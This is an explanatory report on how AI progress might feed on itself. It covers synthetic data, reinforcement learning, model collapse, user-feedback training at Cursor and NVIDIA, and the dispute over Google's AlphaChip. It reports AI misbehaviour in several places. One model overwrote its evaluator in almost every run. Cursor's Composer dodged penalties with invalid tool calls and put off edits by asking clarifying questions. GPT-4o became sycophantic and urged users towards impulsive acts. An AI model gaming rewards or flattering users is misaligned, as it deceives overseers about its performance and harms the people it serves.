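The invented problems still need a verifier. In programming, the inventor can write a short program and an input, the solver predicts the output, and a computer runs the program to check the prediction. In formal mathematics, the inventor can state a theorem, and a proof checker can verify the solver's proof. Neither case needs a human answer key. But the checks don't show whether a problem is worth solving, so the inventor may produce hard puzzles that teach nothing useful elsewhere.

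Without an outside check, self-play can reinforce the model's own mistakes. For example, a developer might reward the answer that most attempts agree on. If the model often makes the same mistake, the majority answer may be wrong, and rewarding it makes the mistake more common. Rad and colleagues note that methods based on majority voting or the model's own confidence can drive a model towards a narrow set of outputs. The range of problems can also narrow. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) studies models that learn from instructions they wrote themselves, and warns that repeated rounds can reduce coverage of rarely used skills.

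### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A data flywheel built on verified attempts could raise a model's success rate without enabling it to solve any new problems. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of 92 per cent. If training raises its pass@1 to 60 per cent, users may think it has gained a new ability, although the original model could already find the solution with enough attempts.

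In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models' pass@k before and after RLVR, using large values of k. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard RLVR often raised pass@1 but did not expand the set of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrank it. Training had made some of the original model's rare solutions even rarer.

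Rad and colleagues' equations give a reason to expect this. If the model never generates a correct solution, training has no success to reinforce, so the success rate stays at zero. If a problem has several correct solutions, the one that was most likely at the start eventually displaces the others.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, from theory and experiments, that RLVR can create new abilities by improving sub-tasks that the model can already solve. A numerical example makes this plausible. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so in practice it cannot do the task. If training on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the long task 36 per cent of the time.

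The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so few solutions are strictly impossible for it. The practical limit is how many attempts a developer can run. By this standard, a solution that appears once in a million attempts is out of reach, and training that makes it common has added something useful.

The choice of problems may also matter a lot. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that standard RLVR has no way past the limit, because the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning give no reward to learn from, but it claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can move the limit. This fits the 20-step example, in which the model has to learn from shorter tasks first. The negative results are therefore good evidence that repeating the standard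 method on a fixed set of problems eventually stops helping, but weaker evidence against a flywheel whose problems get harder as the model improves.

### Model collapse

In model collapse, generative models get worse as they train on the outputs of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes "irreversible defects". Rare events disappear from the data first, and the models' behaviour becomes much narrower.

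Sampling alone can remove rare subjects from training data. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. If it generates 1,000 documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. A model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about the disease, so it could not include it in the training data it produces for the next model. Other rare subjects would disappear in the same way over later generations.

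Whether models collapse depends largely on whether synthetic data replace the real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the original data instead. Test error can then stay bounded over the generations, whereas it keeps growing if the synthetic data replace the earlier data. Adding data is also closer to ordinary practice, since developers have little reason to discard old data.

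Later work has mostly supported the distinction. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves a lower bound on the damage in a simplified statistical case where each generation's data replace the previous generation's. The bound at first grows with the square of the number of generations, so it is a hundred times as high after ten generations as after one. Keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the result qualitatively.

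*Context Collapse* describes a less reassuring result, a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from getting better as its dataset grows. This can be true even if accumulating real data prevents a steady decline, because researchers define "model collapse" in different ways. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data, so a model can collapse by that definition without getting worse from one generation to the next.

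Pretraining experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic data matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training and found no sign of degradation when models trained on a mix of rephrased web text and natural text. Textbook-style documents a model wrote from scratch often worsened performance, in ways that resembled collapse. Rephrasing keeps the facts and topics of a human document, which may explain the difference.

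*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) measures how much real text such rewriting can save. Its models had 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of real text (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one). To match the models trained with simple rephrasing, the baseline would need an estimated 1.48 times as much real text, or 296 million tokens. The best method raised this to 1.80 times, or 360 million tokens. These gains come from very small models and fall far short of an unlimited supply of data.

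Verification helps because it adds information from outside the model. In the studies that *SynthSentry* (2026) reviews, reinforcement on synthetic data restored the normal gains from more training when a signal showed which outputs were correct. But a proof checker can't restore a model's lost knowledge of a rare disease, and a model that learns from its verified successes may still lose variety. Web text is harder to protect than a company's own flywheel because the remedies that *SynthSentry* lists require a developer to control the training loop, know which model wrote the text, or have labels for it. Pages copied from the internet seldom come with labels or a record of which model wrote them.

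### The stock of human text

Synthetic data matter more if human text is running out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate the supply of text from the size of the web. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimate about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

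The effective stock adjusts this total for text quality and repeated training. After removing duplicates, a developer can use only 10 to 40 per cent of web text without significantly harming performance. Training on the same text several times can have the same effect as having three to five times as much text. In a 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens. The largest datasets then had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion, which is why the median forecast for full use of the stock is 2028. Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent confidence interval of 2026 to 2032.

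Public human text could run out sooner than forecast if developers overtrain their models, which means training a small model on more text than is efficient for its size so that it is cheap to run. It could run out later if they need less text for the same result. The forecast doesn't cover images, private documents or conversations with users. Running out would stop one way of improving models, but progress could continue if verified attempts or better algorithms made up for it. Expert demonstrations may not be enough because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people may struggle to write useful ones for systems that surpass them.

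### Better algorithms or better data?

If past progress came mainly from better data, a shortage of good data could slow the software loop even when AI systems are excellent at designing algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that it did. He observes that Qwen3, a recent open-weight model, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to larger datasets that match the tasks people test models on. He also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each, most of which he believes comes from large AI developers.

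Millidge says he has little detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new architectures on old and new datasets, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

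This supports Millidge, but only for the pretraining of small models. Small models may benefit more from careful data selection because they have less capacity for unhelpful text. The experiment also understates the value of model improvements that mainly help by making very large training runs possible. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web crawl, so they improved through better use of a finite stock of text, and repeated selection must eventually reach a limit.

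Cunningham and colleagues contrast Millidge's view with that of Ho and colleagues, who find in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that most algorithmic progress reduces the amount of data models need. Ho and colleagues represent this progress as growth in effective data, the amount of text older methods would have needed to get the same result. They attribute 6.4 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, 0.8 per cent to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and datasets. If models need less text every year, the existing stock lasts longer and data may never become a bottleneck.

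Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether models got better at using data or the data got better. If better data explain part of the gain, their result is compatible with Millidge's claim. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since moved towards that claim. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he suggests that data account for most of the gains, because architectures have changed too little to explain them. He remains unsure because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

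Even if most progress has come from data, AI may be able to continue it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements to datasets are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. An AI agent could propose a new filter, train small models with and without it, and keep the filter if it helps. The stock of text would remain finite, but the software loop would still improve the training data.

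### AI-built training environments

Besides text, training a model to act requires tasks, a verifier and an environment in which the model can try things, such as a simulated computer or website. According to Millidge, AI companies use close copies of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon, as well as browsers, terminals and file systems. They also collect many recordings of people doing tasks. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

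If people have to build every environment, this flywheel needs more human labour as it grows. Millidge sees the effort involved as a reason to expect advanced AI later, because a system that can learn generally shouldn't need so many hand-made examples. AI could remove this limit by writing the tasks, simulated software and tests itself. Chan and colleagues include better training environments among the software advances that could speed up AI progress, but they don't report how many environments AI builds.

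The available evidence on AI-written verifiers is discouraging. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which language models wrote additional tests to repair weak ones. The new tests were defective 61.9 per cent of the time because they rejected the reference solution. Mathematics has a similar problem. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a model translated the original question correctly into formal language. One system translates answers before trying to prove them, and about 84.5 per cent of the answers it accepts are correct.

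A faulty environment can also give a model more control than its builder intended. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It eventually did so in 99.9 per cent of cases, while only 1.2 per cent of its answers were correct. The recorded rewards would have suggested almost perfect performance, and a developer that saved the accepted attempts to train the next model would have collected almost only examples of cheating.

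## What do models learn from their users, and does that data compound?

Users of a deployed model can do some of a verifier's work. They judge things that no program can check, such as whether an answer was helpful or whether an edit fits the rest of a project, and they bring problems that the developer might never have thought of. But their judgements are noisy, and they usually don't record them.

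### From use to training data

The simplest signal from users is an explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. A coding tool also gets a signal without a rating, because the programmer either accepts a suggestion or keeps typing. Corrections carry more information, since the edited version shows what the user wanted. An AI agent leaves the longest record, which includes the files it read, the commands it ran and the changes it made. Its developer can check later whether the user kept those changes. Companies also look for indirect signs of trouble, such as a user who rephrases the same question.

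Developers use much of this data to improve existing products. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training. User data helps the next general model only if the developer also trains that model on it and what the model learns carries over to other tasks.

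### NVIDIA's internal assistant

Even a busy product can yield few labels. The NVIDIA assistant that confused holiday calendars with vacation policy is open to more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom ask it some 2,000 questions a week. In the first three months, Shukla and colleagues collected 1,224 ratings (729 positive and 495 negative), or roughly one for every 21 questions.

They identified two types of failure in the negative ratings: routing errors, like the one behind the vacation question, and rephrasal errors, in which the assistant rewrites a question wrongly before it searches for documents. For instance, it expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". Routing errors accounted for 26 of the 495 cases, or 5.25 per cent, and rephrasal errors for an estimated 3.2 per cent. Fixing both completely would have removed fewer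 than one complaint in ten, because the remaining 91.5 per cent had other causes.

Even finding these errors took a lot of work. People had to read 250 of the complaints to look for rephrasal errors. For routing errors, a language model acted as judge and flagged 140 questions, but only 32 of them had been misrouted. The paper reports that this judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77 per cent, but that is also the share of its flags that were false.

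The engineers then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to replace one with 70 billion in each role.

| Role | Model | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 70 billion parameters, original | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Routing | 8 billion, before fine-tuning | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Routing | 8 billion, after fine-tuning | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Rephrasal | 70 billion parameters, original | 73.8% | 1.9 s |
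| Rephrasal | 8 billion, after fine-tuning | 77.5% | 1.1 s |

The new router was faster and cheaper than the old one but no more accurate. Rephrasal accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but the evidence for this gain is weak. The team chose four real errors and asked a much larger model to write 5,000 synthetic examples like them, then used some for training and others for testing. The test therefore measures performance on invented variations of four mistakes. Users helped the engineers find errors to fix, but the larger model wrote most of the training data.

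### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has far more feedback to work with. Its Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next action after every keystroke or cursor movement, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns the responses into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

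expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10 per cent chance gets −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same amount of typing, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had at least a fifth fewer unwanted ones to ignore. The model had mostly learned when to show nothing, which makes an editor more pleasant to use but would be little help in designing a training algorithm.

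Cursor's method also needs fresh data. It updates the model using rewards for suggestions that the same model made, so after each update, the existing data describe the previous version. Cursor then has to release the new version to users and collect their responses again, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. A company with years of old logs but few current users would have little usable data for this kind of training. In the equation for a firm's stock of training data, μ, the rate at which old data lose value, would be high.

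In March 2026, Cursor reported using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for unexpected declines before release. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. These gains are useful but modest for so much data. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions.

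Composer's general abilities came largely from sources other than its users. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor started with an open-source model, trained it further and then specialised it for the way people use the editor. Programmers' reactions adapted an already capable model to one product, and the experiment doesn't show that those reactions could have created a capable model.

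### When users approve of the wrong thing

Live training also gave Composer new ways to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also later learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward after its monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits.

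Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. But the reward can fail to capture what users want even when they are happy with the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Several things changed at once, including the model's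 use of memory, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the ratings did on their own.

Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. It had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether people liked the answers. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

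Approval is an especially weak check on facts, because people who don't know the answer to their question may not be able to tell a correct reply from a confident mistake. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but a bug in code that a programmer accepted may not appear for months. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work.

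The model's outputs also determine which judgements the company can collect. When Tab shows nothing, the company doesn't learn whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion, and users can't rate an answer that a chat model never gives. If the model wrongly stops offering some kind of help, its logs may therefore contain little evidence of the mistake.

The many sessions without a rating still show which problems people bring, and a developer can reuse some of these problems with an automatic verifier. But a missing rating is hard to interpret, because a user who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

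### Does a larger user base give a lasting lead?

A data flywheel might extend a popular product's lead, because each improvement attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, call this data-enabled learning and give several reasons why it may not protect a company for long. Rivals may find other data or copy the improvement once they can see it. The data may go out of date, or more of it may add little beyond a modest amount. An entrant with a better algorithm can afford to subsidise its early customers, because it has more to gain from the data they generate.

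Web search provides some of the best evidence on diminishing returns to user data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to measure how results for new queries improved as Bing served them more often. The rate at which users clicked on a result rose with the logarithm of the number of times people had made the query, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 searches helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. The paper estimates that access to Google's far larger data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. This estimate rests on strong assumptions, and the paper describes this part of the work as more speculative than the rest.

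Their field experiment, with 2,354 participants, points to other reasons for Google's lead. When they offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 per cent switched, and a third of those chose to stay with Bing afterwards. Many people had apparently underestimated Bing because they had never used it. A company can keep its users, and the data they produce, for reasons largely unrelated to what it learns from them.

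Small gains in accuracy can still matter a great deal in some products. Hagiu and Wright cite driver-assistance systems, where going from 99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy takes far more data than the earlier gains but may decide whether the product is safe enough to use. Coding agents could have a similar threshold, because an agent that makes one serious mistake in 10,000 tasks needs much less supervision than one that makes one in 100.

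In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) is more worried about competition, arguing that market power depends increasingly on control over who generates and gets access to future data, and less on the data a company already has. Cursor's need for fresh responses fits this argument, since a rival can't train in the same way without live users of its own. But the search results suggest that each additional user adds less of an advantage, and a company may need only enough users to fill its training batches.

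Hagiu and Wright distinguish across-user learning, where one customer's data improve the product for others, from within-user learning, where the data improve it only for that customer. For example, a customised company assistant may learn a firm's vocabulary and procedures so well that switching becomes expensive. This helps the provider keep existing customers, but it gives no advantage in attracting new ones and does not improve the next general model.

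### A loop between data and automation

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, examine how data compound across a whole economy. In their model, either people or AI can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Doing a task generates data about it even when people do the work, so workers help train their own replacements. AI's productivity at a task is

productivity = f × D^β

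where D is the amount of useful data, f is a constant for that task, and β (beta) is the elasticity of productivity with respect to data. Farboodi and colleagues assume that β lies between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. If β is 0.5, AI needs four times as much data to become twice as productive.

The data compound because more productive AI does more work and so generates data faster, but the percentage growth rate falls over time. If β is 0.5 and a fixed amount of capital, such as computers, works on a single task, the model implies that output rises by the same amount every year. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. A higher β makes output grow faster, but each doubling still takes longer than the last as long as β is below 1.

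Farboodi and colleagues find that automation across the whole economy can be rapid at first but eventually slows. In the cases that end in full automation, the share of tasks done by people falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time and stood at 10 per cent after ten years, it would take another 90 years to reach 1 per cent. If firms can easily substitute one task for another, they may concentrate AI where they already have the most data and leave some tasks to people permanently. Data that also help with related tasks can prevent this, provided a chain of such spillovers links all the tasks.

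When firms in the model can also invest their output in more capital, growth becomes explosive, meaning that output rises without limit in a finite time. The data loop operates in both versions but produces this result only when capital grows too.

The model may overstate the value of data. It assumes that data never lose their value, whereas Cursor's training quickly makes old responses less useful. The form of its productivity equation also comes from how prediction errors fall with more training data, and Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that treating productivity as the inverse of those errors is a substantial assumption. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models a feedback loop that can become harmful. As firms adopt AI, AI generates a larger share of the available data, data quality falls, and some of the displaced workers get their jobs back.

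### Records of a laboratory's own work

Because data are specific to tasks, an AI company's records of its own research may be more useful to the software loop than a much larger number of consumer chats. A model learns little about training models from a conversation about holiday plans. The record of a research project can contain the original idea, the code, the failed runs, the discussion of what went wrong and the decision to stop, much of which published papers leave out.

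Research records also come with outcomes. A company can find out whether a training run crashed, whether reviewers accepted a code change and whether an improvement on small models held up on large ones. It can then label earlier decisions with their results. Anthropic used such records to test Claude's research judgement, and a company could build training tasks from the same material.

The case for these records is still mostly theoretical. There are far fewer research projects than chats, and the records cover only the approaches that researchers chose to try. Customers' coding sessions may also substitute well for some of the records, because debugging a customer's program takes many of the same skills as debugging a training run. To measure the value of internal records, a company could train one model with them and one without, then compare the two on new research problems.

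A laboratory can also use its own code and experiment logs more freely than its customers' data, which privacy rules and contracts restrict. At NVIDIA, company policy limited the storage of complete questions and answers even for an internal tool, and engineers had to remove personal information to comply with European and Californian privacy law. Hagiu (2024) notes in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* that providers keep models customised for businesses separate, so neither a client's data nor what the model learned from them reaches the general model. Some regulators also ban companies from combining user data across services. Ribera Martínez (2026) argues in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* that these bans conflict with the way language models work and could stifle innovation. A laboratory's internal records can still be sensitive, since staff messages contain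 personal information and a debugging record may include a customer's confidential data.

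## How does AI improve and multiply the chips it runs on, and what data does that yield?

An AI company owns the records of its own software research, but most data about chips belong to other companies. AI already helps engineers design chips, mainly at steps whose results a computer can score. It contributes much less to building the factories that make the chips.

### From specification to tape-out

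Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do. Architects decide how many computing units it will have, how much memory to put beside them and how to connect everything. Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware language at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data move through the chip at each tick of its clock. Verification engineers look for mistakes in this description. In synthesis, software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Layout gives every component a position and every wire a route. After final checks of timing, power and manufacturing rules, known as sign-off, the company sends the design to a manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

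Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts design time at 12 to 24 months for older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced ones. It estimates that a 3-nanometre chip costs $600–650 million to design and that labour accounts for roughly 50 to 70 per cent of design costs. Sequoia has an interest in making the current process look slow, because it has invested in a company that promises faster chip design, but Google's experience is similar. According to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026), Google had worked on its eighth-generation AI chips for two years before announcing them. Manufacturing then takes many more months.

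Because of these delays, designers have to guess what future AI models will need. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes that the company must consider which technologies and demands will exist when a chip reaches the market. Several years ago, Google expected demand for running models to grow, and it has now split its AI chip, the TPU, into one version for training models and another for running them. Faster design would let designers make such decisions later, when they know more.

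### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, automates part of the layout step. A block of a chip can contain a few million standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as single logic gates, and a few hundred macros, which are much larger components such as memory arrays. The positions of the macros affect wire length, and therefore the chip's speed and power use. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares layout to a game that starts with an empty board and adds one component per move.

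Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the steps:

1. A program divides the area of the block into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters.
2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler method positions the clusters around them.
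4. The program calculates a proxy cost for the layout. The network's reward is the negative of this cost, so training makes placements that lead to low costs more likely.

The cost is a proxy because finding out the real speed and power use of a layout would mean routing all its wires. With the weights that Cheng and colleagues use,

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. Each is scaled so that lower is better. For Ariane, an open-source processor core, Google's best published layout scored 0.098 for wirelength, 0.511 for density and 0.868 for congestion, which gives a proxy cost of about 0.79.

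Before AlphaChip lays out a new TPU block, it practises on blocks from earlier generations, such as memory controllers. Google supplies the netlists, AlphaChip tries its own placements, and the proxy cost scores them, so it doesn't need human layouts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a network without practice took 48 hours to approach the quality that a practised one reached in six. It also reports that practice on more blocks led to better layouts of new ones.

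*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first paper on AlphaChip, compares the system's layouts with those of human experts. On one block, AlphaChip's layout used 6 per cent less wire and 16 per cent less area than the experts' layout, but its signals missed their deadlines by a larger total. AlphaChip took less than six hours per block, while the experts could take several weeks. Saving four weeks would shorten a two-year project by only about 4 per cent.

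Google has used AlphaChip more with each TPU generation. It taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. It has also used seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own designs.

Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* presents AlphaChip as part of a continuous loop between AI research and hardware, since Google trains Gemini on TPUs. But AlphaChip is a separate neural network, so a better Gemini doesn't make it better at placing macros. AlphaEvolve comes closer to completing the loop, because it runs on Gemini and has simplified a circuit in a TPU.

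### The dispute over AlphaChip

In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, the AlphaChip researchers claimed that their layouts were better than or comparable to human ones in all key metrics. Two groups tested the method and disagreed with that claim. One worked inside Google and included the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, but Google declined to publish the group's study. The other, Cheng and colleagues, published its first results in 2023. Markov (2023) drew on both evaluations to argue that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method. He also claimed that errors in the conduct, analysis and reporting of the research undermined the *Nature* paper's integrity.

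*Nature* announced an investigation of the AlphaChip paper in September 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that an expert who had praised the paper in a commentary for the journal retracted the commentary. A year later, *Nature* published an addendum by the AlphaChip researchers and removed its warning to readers. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal's conclusion that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov maintained that the addendum didn't address his main concerns. The journal's decision supports the paper's reporting, but it doesn't show whether AlphaChip beats methods not tested in the paper.

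Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 tests used a weakened version of AlphaChip. They say Cheng's group gave it no practice blocks, collected experience with 26 programs instead of 512, and stopped training too early. They also object that the group tested it on older manufacturing processes, which pose different layout problems. The lack of practice is the most serious objection, because learning from earlier blocks is supposed to be AlphaChip's main advantage.

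Cheng and colleagues have since repeated their work to address these objections. They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, allowed twice the suggested number of training rounds, used 256 programs to collect experience and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. They also improved their version of simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves its score. To avoid getting stuck on a layout that no single change would improve, it also accepts some changes that worsen the score, but fewer as the search goes on.

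They compared the methods on three designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, while AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in more than half. A commercial tool from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, produced the shortest wiring in eight cases. The table gives the results for the BlackParrot design in an older 45-nanometre process. Lower is better in every column, and the computing column counts each graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

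| Method | Wire length | Total timing violations | Proxy cost | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with practice | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 0.97 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 0.88 | 896 |
| Cadence's tool | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 m | 322 ns | 1.26 | – |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the smallest timing violations, which suggests that AlphaChip may be optimising the wrong thing. Cheng and colleagues checked this on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layouts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with final wire length but only 0.09 with total timing violations. All 30 layouts had fairly low proxy costs, so the proxy may still separate bad layouts from reasonable ones well, but it seems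 to be a poor guide for choosing among the reasonable ones.

The new tests give mixed evidence on the value of practice. On a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch in three attempts but succeeded when it started from a practised network. Annealing still produced 12 per cent shorter wiring on that design, and took 10 hours rather than 189. On the ordinary version of Ariane, practice saved little time, contrary to what Goldie and colleagues report. Google had stated in its documentation in 2022 that training from scratch on Ariane gave results at least as good as those in the paper.

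Google's chip engineers keep choosing AlphaChip's layouts, which is the company's best evidence that the tool works. TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not accept worse chips to make a research paper look good. They also report a blind internal study from 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They can't publish the details because the tools' licences forbid public comparisons.

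The critics' best evidence is a set of tests that other researchers can inspect and repeat. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the *Nature* results as of November 2025. Both sides could be right about the designs they tested, since AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks that resemble the blocks it trained on and worse on public designs. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AlphaChip is useful to Google, but doesn't establish that it is better than good conventional software.

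### Hardware code and manufacturing

Language models can help at an earlier stage by writing RTL, much as they write software. Hardware code has good automatic checks. A simulator can run a circuit on test inputs, and a formal tool can sometimes prove that two versions of a circuit behave identically on every input. These checks make it relatively safe to let a model simplify an existing circuit, as AlphaEvolve did.

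A new circuit is harder to check because there is no correct version to compare it with. Instead, somebody has to write tests from the specification the model was given, which is usually in ordinary language. If the model writes both the circuit and the tests, it may misread the specification the same way both times, and the circuit will pass. Such mistakes are expensive because the company may have to manufacture the chip again, whereas a software company can send out a correction the next day. Models also have less hardware code than software code to learn from, because chip companies keep most of their designs secret.

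AI can also help manufacture chips. A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer through a mask. The finest patterns blur, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask until a simulation shows the right pattern on the wafer. A neural network trained on masks already solved by simulation can quickly propose a new one, which the simulator then only has to check and correct. During production, instruments measure the width and alignment of the printed lines. A model can learn from these measurements which machine settings tend to cause defects, so engineers can adjust them before the next wafers arrive.

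Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, because chip research involves more varied tasks and requires physical tests of new materials and machines.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, later founded Ricursive Intelligence to complete the chip technology loop (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that the company focuses on the stages from synthesis to sign-off, which come after engineers have written and verified the RTL.

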